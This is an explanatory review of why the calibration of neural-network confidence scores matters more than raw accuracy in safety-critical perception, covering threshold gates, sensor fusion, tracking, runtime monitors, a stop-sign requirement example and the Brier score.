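# Calibrated confidence and raw accuracy in safety-critical machine learning components

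## What a confidence score is and why its calibration matters to safety

A confidence score is a machine learning component's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that one of its outputs is correct. For example, a car's camera-based object detector might draw a box around part of an image and label it "pedestrian" with a score of 0.92. A component is well calibrated if its scores match how often its outputs are correct, so that 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, and a component can have high accuracy but poor calibration, or the reverse.

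Software that combines data from several sensors can use the score to decide how much weight to give the camera, and a runtime monitor (a function that watches the component in operation) can trigger a fallback such as slowing down when the score drops too low. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstacle ahead. These safeguards fail if the score is high when it should be low, and accuracy does not measure whether this happens.

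### From raw outputs to scores

For each class that a neural network classifier can choose, its last layer produces a raw number, the logit, which may be negative or far larger than 1. The softmax function turns the logits v₁, v₂, … into scores:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + …)

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the output, and that highest score usually serves as the confidence score. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report of the European Union's aviation safety agency and the avionics company Daedalean, illustrate this with a network that looks for other aircraft:

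| Image | Output | Score for rotorcraft | Score for fixed-wing | Score for background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed-wing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Rotorcraft | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The formula gives no reason to read image 2's score of 0.70 as a 70% chance of a helicopter. Logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 would produce the scores for image 2. If all three were doubled, rotorcraft would still have the highest score, but that score would rise to 0.91. Doubling the logits for every image raises the average score without changing any predicted label. The accuracy therefore stays the same, so at most one of the two versions can be calibrated.

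In principle, training moves the scores towards true probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that this guarantees calibration only at the loss's minimum and with unlimited data. Real networks overfit. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its scores, as Guo and colleagues observed. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those same images got worse. A developer who picks the version with the lowest error may therefore get worse probabilities.

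### Accuracy, calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Written out, a component is perfectly calibrated if

P(output correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A component is overconfident when its outputs are correct less often than its scores imply, and underconfident when they are correct more often. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical values. A component that gives 0.52 to every correct output and 0.51 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

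This definition covers only the class with the highest score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes stricter versions: one requires the scores for each class to be calibrated separately, and another requires the whole set of scores to be calibrated jointly. Lane notes that the strictest version could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. In Image 3 above, for example, the output is "background", but the 0.2 that the network assigned to "aircraft" matters more for collision avoidance.

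No finite test set contains enough outputs with a score of exactly 0.9137 to check the formula directly, so analysts group outputs with similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the score; a calibrated component follows the diagonal. The same information fits in a table, here for an invented test set of 1,000 outputs:

| Score range | Outputs | Mean score | Share correct | Gap |
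|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 120 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

This component is about 76% accurate but its average score is about 0.85, so it is overconfident, most clearly at the high scores on which a system is most likely to act. Its scores do discriminate to some degree between correct and incorrect outputs, since the share correct rises with the score. The column of counts is worth keeping because it shows whether a large gap between score and accuracy affects half of the outputs or only a handful. Guo and colleagues warn that the plotted diagram omits these counts.

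### Two components with the same accuracy

Suppose two components are both correct 90% of the time, but one gives every output a confidence score of 0.9 and the other gives every output a score of 0.999. Over 10,000 outputs, each makes 1,000 errors, so accuracy metrics can't distinguish them. But a score of 0.999 implies only 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, so the second component's scores understate its error rate by a factor of 100.

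Suppose two components are each right 90% of the time, but one always reports a confidence of 0.9 and the other always reports 0.999. Each is part of a system that can either act on an output or slow down. Acting on a wrong output causes 100 units of harm, and slowing down causes 1, so both systems sensibly slow down whenever the score is below 0.99. The system with the 0.9 component always slows down, which causes 1 unit of harm per output. The system with the 0.999 component never slows down and is wrong one time in ten, which causes an average of 10 units per output. Because the components are equally accurate and the systems follow the same rule, the difference in harm comes from calibration.

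The 0.9 component is also inadequate, because a car that always slows down is safe but of little use. Lane describes the same situation with ten outputs that all have a score of 0.7, seven of them correct. These scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help find the three errors. To catch individual errors, a monitor needs a score that drops when the output is wrong, a property called discrimination. The score must also be calibrated if the threshold is to correspond to a known level of risk.

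### What functional safety asks for

Safety engineers list a system's hazards, rate their severity, derive requirements that keep the risk acceptable, and collect evidence that the finished system meets them. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electric and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but don't perform their task well enough. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain that perception fits this process poorly because ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that engineers can specify all functionality, and nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like except by supplying a training set. Under the draft they reviewed of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, manufacturers had to support the claim of acceptable perception with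 at least the rates of missed objects and ghost objects. Other metrics, presumably including calibration, were optional for that claim.

Average accuracy over a test set is a poor measure of safety risk. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) explains, ordinary machine learning gives each example the same weight, whereas risk in the safety sense is exposure multiplied by severity. Rare events with severe outcomes can therefore matter as much as frequent mild ones. If 20 images in a test set of 10,000 show a pedestrian at night, a classifier that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The test set is also only a sample and may leave out parts of the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is specified to operate).

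Hazard analysis also distinguishes noticed errors from unnoticed ones, which accuracy does not. In their assessment of an advisory system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, Cima and colleagues rate erroneous guidance as minor if the system warns the crew about it, major if it doesn't, and hazardous if it doesn't and there is an actual threat. These ratings are for whole-system failures and the document is not binding guidance, but they apply fairly directly to confidence scores. If a monitor relies on a component's score, overconfidence makes the system miss errors that it could have warned about.

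A calibration figure, like an accuracy figure, is usually an average over the test set. For example, a detector might give every output a score of 0.9 but be correct 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night. If 80% of the test data comes from daytime, the detector is correct 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at night. Measuring calibration instead of accuracy therefore doesn't remove the need to test night-time data separately.

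### What researchers found in 2005 and 2017

Forecasters and statisticians studied calibration long before it became a concern for neural networks. That concern comes largely from two contrasting results. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues, who report that finding, found worse calibration in deeper networks. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate but overconfident. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between score and observed correctness, was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet.

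Those two numbers show the contrast at its largest. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same two designs had gaps of 3.02% and 4.6%. Still, most of the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had gaps between 4% and 10%. The gap tended to grow with depth, width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They do not claim to have shown that these factors cause the gap.

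Minderer and colleagues found that several of the best image classifiers of 2021 were well calibrated, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some newer ones were underconfident on familiar kinds of data. Each component's calibration therefore has to be measured, because the overconfidence seen in neural networks in 2017 may not apply to it.

### The claim that calibration is the safety-relevant property

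The claim to test is that safety depends more on the calibration of a component's confidence scores than on its raw accuracy. Much of the case for it comes from Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. They start from physical measurement. An engineer measuring a length never learns the true length, so the international guide to measurement uncertainty treats accuracy as a qualitative idea and has engineers estimate uncertainty instead, which is the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity. Czarnecki and Salay apply this to perception in general. A vehicle turns a real situation into sensor data, then classifies the data as an instance of a concept, such as "pedestrian, standing still", and some uncertainty about the true state always remains. Hazard analysis should then determine which facts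 the vehicle has to establish and how much uncertainty is tolerable in each driving situation. For example, safety requires a limit on uncertainty about large potholes, but not about slight road roughness, which affects only comfort.

They name seven factors that feed this uncertainty:

| Factor | What can go wrong | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | People disagree on what counts as a pedestrian | Expert review, disagreement among labellers |
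| Development coverage | Relevant situations are missing or too few in the data | Coverage statistics, field testing |
| Situation | Distance, darkness or occlusion hides the object | Tests that vary these conditions |
| Sensor | Range, resolution or noise limits the data | Sensitivity studies |
| Labelling | Labellers make mistakes or disagree | Established methods from labelling practice |
| Model | Nobody knows quite what the network has learned | Confidence measures at run time |
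| Operational domain | Operation differs from training | Detection of novel inputs |

This position paper reports no experiments, and it covers more kinds of uncertainty than one network's score can capture. A score can reflect the blur and distance in an image, but it can hardly reflect a concept definition that omits scooter riders, or a camera that has slipped out of alignment since training. The framework also uses accuracy, because test-set accuracy is one of the observations from which engineers estimate the uncertainty. Connecting the framework to calibration takes a further inference, which seems right, that a score can show that a component stays within a bound on uncertainty only if the score matches the frequency of errors in the driving situation concerned.

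Cima and colleagues advise analyzing calibration carefully whenever a network outputs confidences, especially when a filter uses those confidences to track objects over time. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) calibrates a direct estimate of the probability that the system will be safe a few time steps ahead.

The main objections are these:

- Some decisions need only a good ranking: The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) grants that ranking advertisements by their chance of a click takes no calibration, and *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) asks for confidence values that are high for correct predictions, which is discrimination.
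- A calibrated score can be uninformative, like the constant 0.9.
- Good calibration overall can hide overconfidence in the one slice where errors are deadly.
- Calibration may not survive a change in operating conditions, and Hekler and colleagues found that correcting the scores beforehand can even make matters worse when the change is extreme.
- Safety belongs to the whole system, and while *The missing link* (2021) offers a template for arguing from the properties of a perception component to the safety of the vehicle, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) still calls the effect of perception errors on system safety an unsolved problem.

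## Tracing what the rest of the system does with the score

A wrong score does no harm until another part of the system acts on it. Anyone who specifies or reviews a learned component should therefore start by listing every piece of software that reads its score and the assumptions built into each one. Some software needs only the correct ranking of outputs, but software that does arithmetic with the score also depends on its numerical value.

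### Threshold gates

The simplest component that uses the score is a gate, which passes an output if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hands-off driving, which lets drivers release the steering wheel on suitable highways. Perception software checks the lane boundaries and road geometry, and the function becomes available only when confidence in these conditions is high. If the software wrongly reports suitable conditions, drivers may let go when they still need to steer.

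Their analysis under ISO 26262 put this hazard in the lowest category, because the driver stays responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard, which could cause life-threatening injuries, required further risk assessment. A list of the score's consumers that includes only the parts with an ISO 26262 integrity level would therefore miss this gate.

A gate works as intended only if the outputs it passes are wrong no more often than its designer planned for. The threshold's numerical value hardly matters if the designer has measured that error rate on representative data. But if the designer chose 0.99 because a 1% error rate was tolerable given the harm an error would do, the scores have to be calibrated.

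Using one threshold for several classes also makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for each class. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a detector scores every banana above 0.5 and every person below it. A car that acts only on detections scored above 0.5 would react to the bananas and ignore the people, even if the detector ranked the outputs within each class perfectly.

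The system may discard the score after the gate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study such a case in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, where an automatic emergency braking controller receives only a 0 or a 1 from perception. From labelled data they estimate how the chance of a detection varies with the state of the system, allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, and compute a lower bound on the probability that the car stays safe. In their tests, which included an object detector in a driving simulator, the bounds held where those of simpler methods did not. Once the designer has fixed the threshold, this safety argument depends on detection rates for each driving state and does not require calibrated scores.

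### Probabilistic fusion

Fusion software combines several sensors' evidence into one probability, and it is where miscalibration does its damage most directly. Let H mean that an obstacle is present, and let z₁ and z₂ be the readings of a camera and a radar. Suppose the readings are conditionally independent: given that an obstacle is present, or given that none is, one reading carries no further information about the other. Bayes' rule then gives the form found in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026):

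P(H | z₁, z₂) ∝ P(H) · p(z₁ | H) · p(z₂ | H)

Dividing by the same expression for "no obstacle" leaves odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

fused odds = prior odds × [p(z₁ | H) / p(z₁ | no H)] × [p(z₂ | H) / p(z₂ | no H)]

The two ratios in brackets are likelihood ratios. Detectors usually output scores s₁ and s₂ instead. If a score is a calibrated probability, its odds equal the prior odds times that sensor's likelihood ratio. With an even prior, where an obstacle is as likely as not beforehand, the prior odds are 1 and each likelihood ratio is simply s / (1 − s). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-odds:

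L(fused) = L(s₁) + L(s₂), where L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose the camera gives a 1% probability of an obstacle, the radar gives 90%, and the car brakes when the fused probability exceeds 50%. Suppose also that an obstacle is present in 20% of the cases where the camera gives 1%.

| | Camera score taken at face value | Camera score corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera probability | 1% | 20% |
| Camera log-odds | −4.60 | −1.39 |
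| Radar log-odds (90%) | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| Sum | −2.40 | +0.81 |
| Fused probability | 8% | 69% |
| Action | No braking | Braking |

The camera's accuracy is the same in both columns. It outputs "no obstacle" either way and is right in 80% of these cases. Only its confidence score differs, and that score determines whether the system overrides the radar's correct warning.

The damage is large because the score is close to zero. Moving from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25, while the same 19-percentage-point increase from 50% to 69% multiplies them by just over 2. Scores near 0 and 1 therefore need the closest checks in a component that feeds fusion.

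*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) shows a case where the same mechanism helps. Its colour and thermal detectors both mistook statues for pedestrians. A common method of merging overlapping boxes keeps the higher score, so the false pedestrian remained. Probabilistic fusion lowered the score because one detector had given a low one. It would also suppress a real pedestrian if the low score were wrong.

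One remedy is to treat the raw score as a measurement rather than a probability. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) takes a calibration layer that an earlier study introduced for one sensor and extends it to several. The layer uses Bayes' rule to turn the score, together with the position and size of the box, into a probability that an object is present. In the example above, such a layer would have to learn that a camera score of 1% is only 4 times as common without an obstacle as with one, rather than the 99 times that the score implies at face value.

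Even with calibrated scores, the software must subtract the prior's log-odds once if the prior isn't 50%, and omitting this step can change the result a great deal. If obstacles are present in only 1% of cases, a camera score of 1% adds no information, so the fused probability is the radar's 90%.

A system that combines scores must also account for any dependence between them. Under an even prior, two independent calibrated scores of 90% combine to almost 99%, but if the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes, the correct figure is still 90%. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises engineers either to model the dependence or to use a conservative fusion rule that stays valid when they don't know the correlation. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* reports a better log-average miss rate after adding a detector that was not independent of the others, but that metric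 depends on the order of the scores, so the gain doesn't show that the fused probabilities were right.

### Tracking over time

A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and estimates where it is heading. Cima and colleagues set out what standard filters assume about the errors in these detections:

- The errors average zero.
- Their covariance, which describes how large they are and how they vary together, is known in advance.
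- Errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

The Kalman filter uses the covariance to set how far each measurement moves the estimate. It remains the best linear estimator even if the errors are not normally distributed. A low average error on test data does not establish any of the three assumptions, since the average can still be low when there is a small systematic error.

The assumption about successive frames is the most likely to fail for a learned component. As Cima and colleagues explain, an error may affect only one frame and disappear when a few pixels change. It may also come from conditions that were rare in the training data, in which case the component will probably get the next frame wrong too.

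Suppose a tracker starts from an even prior and adds log-odds frame by frame, and five frames in a row give a calibrated 20% chance of an obstacle. The tracker's combined probability falls to about 0.1%, which is right if the frames are independent. But if the detector struggles in all five because the pedestrian wears a dark coat, the frames give nearly the same evidence and the right figure stays close to 20%. The single-frame score is calibrated in both cases, so a calibration test on single frames can't detect this error.

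*The missing link* defines hazardous errors over whole sequences, such as a drive in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

### Planners that weigh expected harm

A planner can also use probabilities by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm and choosing the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, there is an unclear object on each of two paths. The model assigns the object on the left a 1% probability of being a pedestrian, with a harm of 100 units, and the object on the right a 50% probability of being a barrier, with a harm of 4. The expected harms are 1 and 2, so the planner goes left. If objects with that 1% score are actually pedestrians 5% of the time, the left path's expected harm is 5, and the planner has chosen the worse path.

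A planner therefore needs the stricter, class-by-class calibration that Lane describes. Good ranking is not enough, because the planner compares products of probability and harm.

### Runtime monitors that switch to a fallback

ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes the usual monitor-and-fallback architecture. A complex function such as a neural network controls the vehicle while a safety monitor checks it. When a check fails, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. This design appeals to developers because they can assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a high standard and put less effort into assuring the network.

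Cima and colleagues describe an application to an aircraft that taxies along a runway centreline. Its monitor can stop the aircraft in three situations:

- Satellite and inertial navigation place it too far outside the safety margins.
- A conventional vision algorithm disagrees significantly with the network about the centreline.
- A second network flags the image as unlike the training data. The designers did not trust this check enough to rely on it for safety.

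None of these checks uses the network's own confidence score. A monitor that does use it is much easier to build, but it depends on how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the same network produces both the output and the score.

Cima and colleagues accept that the architecture can work but object to treating it as a general substitute for assuring the network. A monitor may need to be as complex as the system it monitors to recognise danger. To notice that another aircraft has entered the runway, for example, it has to solve much the same perception problem as the main system, and it will be at least as hard to assure. Developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main function.

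Their other objections concern the fallback. Stopping is simple, but a stationary car on a highway may be in more danger than a moving one. Switching to the fallback can add behaviour that is hard to analyse, and they count Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture. Even a perfect monitor would show only that the system detects its failures, not that it does its job, because the failures could still be frequent. They would give a high assurance level to the network, the tracker and the check for unfamiliar inputs together.

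The objection is persuasive for monitors that must interpret a scene, but less so for the navigation check, which needs only a position and a safety margin. For a monitor built on the confidence score, it means the developer must supply strong evidence about the score itself, across the operating conditions in which the fallback is supposed to help.

### End-to-end driving models

Some systems have no intermediate output that engineers can check. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, and may never produce a score for "pedestrian". Cima and colleagues recommend confining the learned component to single images and leaving the rest to conventional software, which preserves an intermediate output.

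The prediction left to calibrate is about the whole system. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict the probability that a car will stay on the track for the next k frames. They compare models that predict this probability directly with models that first forecast the upcoming images and then evaluate whether those are safe.

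Mao and colleagues tested both on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole-balancing task and small physical cars. The models that forecast images first did better over long horizons. They also found it easier to predict calibrated probabilities far ahead than a plain "safe" or "unsafe". But forecasting errors build up, so the forecast images drift from the training data and the safety estimates lose their calibration. They correct for this by adapting the safety evaluator during operation, without new labels. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) addresses the same kind of estimate.

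These tasks are small compared with driving on public roads, but they show that removing the internal scores moves the calibration problem to the level of the vehicle. Low predicted chances of safety are then harder to confirm with data from normal operation, because once a fallback acts on one, nobody observes what would have happened without the fallback.

### A stop-sign requirement that average precision cannot verify

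A published safety example shows what happens when requirements leave the use of the score unstated. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and BSI, the British standards body, issued a worked example of it in January 2025. In it, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives three safety requirements for a camera-based stop-sign detector:

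- **SR1:** The detector finds stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where no stop sign exists, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The wording of SR2 is ambiguous. If 99% is a score threshold, the detector must never give a false stop sign a score above 0.99, but may produce any number of false signs at 0.98. If 99% is a rate, the detector must stay silent in at least 99% of the frames without a stop sign. At ten frames a second, that would still permit a false sign every ten seconds on average. (Read literally, SR2 would even allow false detections in 99% of frames, which Hawkins can't have meant.)

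Hawkins then turns all three into one requirement for the learned component: its mean average precision (mAP) in detecting stop signs must be at least 0.90. To compute average precision, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Mark each detection as correct if its box overlaps a true sign sufficiently, and as false otherwise.
2. Sort all detections from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, and after each detection compute precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all true signs found so far).
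4. Take the area under the curve of precision against recall.

The mean of this area over the classes is the mAP. Some benchmarks also average over several overlap thresholds, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains.

The scores are used only in step 2, to sort the detections, so any change that keeps their order leaves every later number the same. *Beyond mAP* (2022) illustrates how order matters with an example of ten objects and ten detections, one of them false. Average precision is 0.81 if the false detection has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest, which would just meet Hawkins's requirement.

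That second case can test both readings of SR2. Suppose the nine correct detections score between 0.90 and 0.98 and the false one scores 0.60. The false detection's score does not exceed 0.99, so the detector satisfies SR2 as a score threshold. If the correct detections instead score between 0.996 and 0.999 and the false one scores 0.995, the detector violates SR2 under this reading, even though the order and the average precision of 0.90 are unchanged.

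Average precision can't be used to verify the rate either. Adding 1,000 frames without a stop sign, each with one false detection that scores below all the correct ones, leaves average precision at 0.90 because recall no longer rises at the low-scoring end of the list. The system's threshold determines whether the false signs reach the rest of the car, and *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* points out that average precision does not provide a threshold.

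The invariance has limits. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) notes that recalibration can raise average precision if it changes the order of detections, for example by correcting small and large boxes differently. When a benchmark caps the number of detections per image, keeping detections of one class can also exclude those of another. On LVIS, a benchmark with over a thousand classes, Dave and colleagues raised average precision from 22.6 to 23.8 by discarding confident detections of common classes to make room for less confident ones of rare classes. They show with a small example that this can raise average precision even when the detector is perfectly calibrated. Average precision does not measure calibration, even with these exceptions.

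Hawkins says developers must justify how the mAP limit satisfies all three safety requirements, but explains only how box overlap relates to the distance in SR3. None of the document's ten numbered requirements (three for safety, two for the learned component and five for data) concerns calibration. The document covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so the specification may address calibration elsewhere.

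The omission probably begins with the system description, in which Hawkins gives the detector's output as boxes and labels, with no score. These go to an object database of limited size, which must merge or discard objects, and then to a component that decides whether there is enough evidence to act. Both steps could well depend on a score, and a revised SR2 would have to specify the score, threshold and error rate. Filling in a table like the one below for the actual system, before anyone writes requirements, would reveal the gap.

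| Consumer | What it assumes | Hazard if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold gate | Outputs above the threshold are wrong no more often than intended, in every class | Hands-off driving becomes available where the driver must steer |
| Object database that discards low scores | Scores are comparable between classes | The system drops a pedestrian and keeps a traffic sign |
| Probabilistic fusion | Scores are calibrated, the prior is right and sensor errors are conditionally independent | A falsely low camera score cancels a correct radar warning |
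| Tracker | Errors average zero, have a known covariance and are uncorrelated between frames | Repeated errors build up to near certainty that the road is clear |
| Planner that weighs harm | Probabilities are calibrated for every harmful class, including unlikely ones | The vehicle takes the more dangerous path |
| Runtime monitor that uses the score | The score drops when the output is wrong | The fallback stays off during a failure |
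| Safety predictor for an end-to-end model | The predicted chance of staying safe matches the observed frequency | The fallback starts too late |

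## Deciding whether calibrated probabilities are needed or a good ranking is enough

A threshold gate can work well with scores that are too poorly calibrated for fusion software or a planner. An engineer has to measure calibration and discrimination (how well the scores separate good outputs from bad) separately to decide which one a component needs and whether it has it. The Brier score is a good place to start because it splits exactly into a calibration term, a discrimination term, and a remainder that depends only on accuracy.

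### The Brier score and its three terms

For N outputs with scores sᵢ, let yᵢ be 1 if output i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two:

BS = (1/N) · Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect component gets 0, and one that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Now sort the outputs into groups, so that the nₖ outputs in group k all have the score sₖ and a share oₖ of them is correct. The correct outputs each contribute (1 − sₖ)² and the wrong ones sₖ², which averages to (sₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ) for the group. The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the spread that remains because the group mixes correct and wrong outputs, and its average over the groups equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the oₖ, where ō is the overall accuracy. This gives the decomposition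 named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) · (sₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) · (oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The names are a little misleading. Reliability is an error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, so a high value is good. Here are two invented models, each correct on 900 of 1,000 outputs:

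| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.90 on all 1,000 | 0.99 on 800, 0.80 on 200 |
| Share correct | 90% | 95% of the 800, 70% of the 200 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0033 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.0100 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

Model B is overconfident in both groups, but it is more useful than Model A. A gate that passes only Model B's 0.99 outputs lets through 40 errors instead of 100. It sends the other 60 errors to the fallback, along with 140 correct outputs. This kind of gate wouldn't work with Model A, which cannot separate good outputs from bad.

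B's fault is also easier to repair. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.80 with 0.70 reduces its reliability term to zero and its Brier score to 0.0800. No function of A's score can reduce A's Brier score that far, because A gives every case the same score.

However, additional information, such as whether it is day or night, could improve Model A. The earlier detector, which gives every output 0.9 and looks calibrated only because day and night average out, is an example of Model A. Calibrating it separately for day and night would give scores of 0.95 and 0.70, making it identical to the repaired Model B. A model can be calibrated on average without any discrimination, but calibration within each slice requires its scores to differ between slices with different accuracy.

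*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) builds on a general version of this point. If a model's scores are calibrated across enough subgroups of inputs, a second model trained to predict its mistakes can't do better than the scores. A reviewer can test a component's score by training such a second model. If the second model predicts errors in held-out data better than the score does, the score is missing information the component could have used.

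The total Brier score can mislead anyone who only needs a gate. Suppose Model C sorts the outputs into the same two groups as B but scores them 0.999 and 0.99. Its reliability term is 0.0187, and its Brier score is 0.0987, worse than A's. But a gate that passes only the outputs C scores at 0.999 works exactly as well as the gate on B. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to using the Brier score to evaluate error detection for this reason. Reporting the score's terms separately mostly solves this problem for scores between 0 and 1.

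### Why one fixed gate needs only the order

To set up a gate, a developer can collect representative data, sort the outputs by score and move the threshold until the outputs above it meet the target error rate. If the developer then squares every score and changes the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81 to match, the same outputs pass and the system makes the same errors. This holds for any strictly increasing transformation, however badly it distorts the calibration.

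Jaeger and colleagues generalise the argument to every use that selects outputs by score without interpreting the raw values. The developer can set the threshold to reject a chosen share of outputs, or to keep the error rate among accepted outputs below a chosen limit. Neither requires calibrated scores. The score could even be a distance from the training data instead of a probability, provided that it ranks errors low.

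In practice, some operations that look harmless do change the order:

- **Rounding.** Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax scores very close to 1 become exactly 1 when a computer stores too few digits, which erases the order among them. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10, the chance that a random correct output outscored a random wrong one was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. The accuracy was 98.8% throughout.
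- **Binning.** Histogram binning, a recalibration method, gives all scores within a range the same value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for gates because the choice among tied outputs becomes effectively random.
- **Temperature scaling.** This method divides all logits by one number. That preserves the order of the classes within an image, but with three or more classes it can reorder images. An image with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a top score of 0.73, and one with logits 1.8, 0 and 0 has 0.75. Dividing by 2 gives 0.62 and 0.55, so the images swap places.

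The rounding result matters most for embedded hardware, where developers often reduce numerical precision to save memory and time. They should check the ranking on the software that will run in the vehicle, since an accuracy test would not show whether rounding has made it worse.

### Risk-coverage curves

A selective classifier is a component that may decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually selective risk as well. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off for every threshold.

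For the models above, assuming that the gate picks at random among tied scores, the curves run through these points:

| Coverage | Risk, Model A | Risk, Model B | Risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a component is 90% accurate and its confidence score ranks outputs perfectly, it accepts every correct output first and makes no errors until coverage exceeds 90%. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a component falls short of this ideal. They show that poor ranking causes only part of the gap, so improving the confidence score can't close all of it. Ambiguous inputs, networks too weak for the task, finite test data and changed conditions also contribute.

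The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. It is 0.100 for Model A, 0.055 for Model B and 0.005 for a perfect ranking.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this average gives too much weight to a few high-scoring errors. If the highest-scoring output of 1,000 is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls only slowly as more outputs are accepted. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, a method with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC because of a handful of high-scoring errors, out of 446 in total. The images that caused these high-scoring errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

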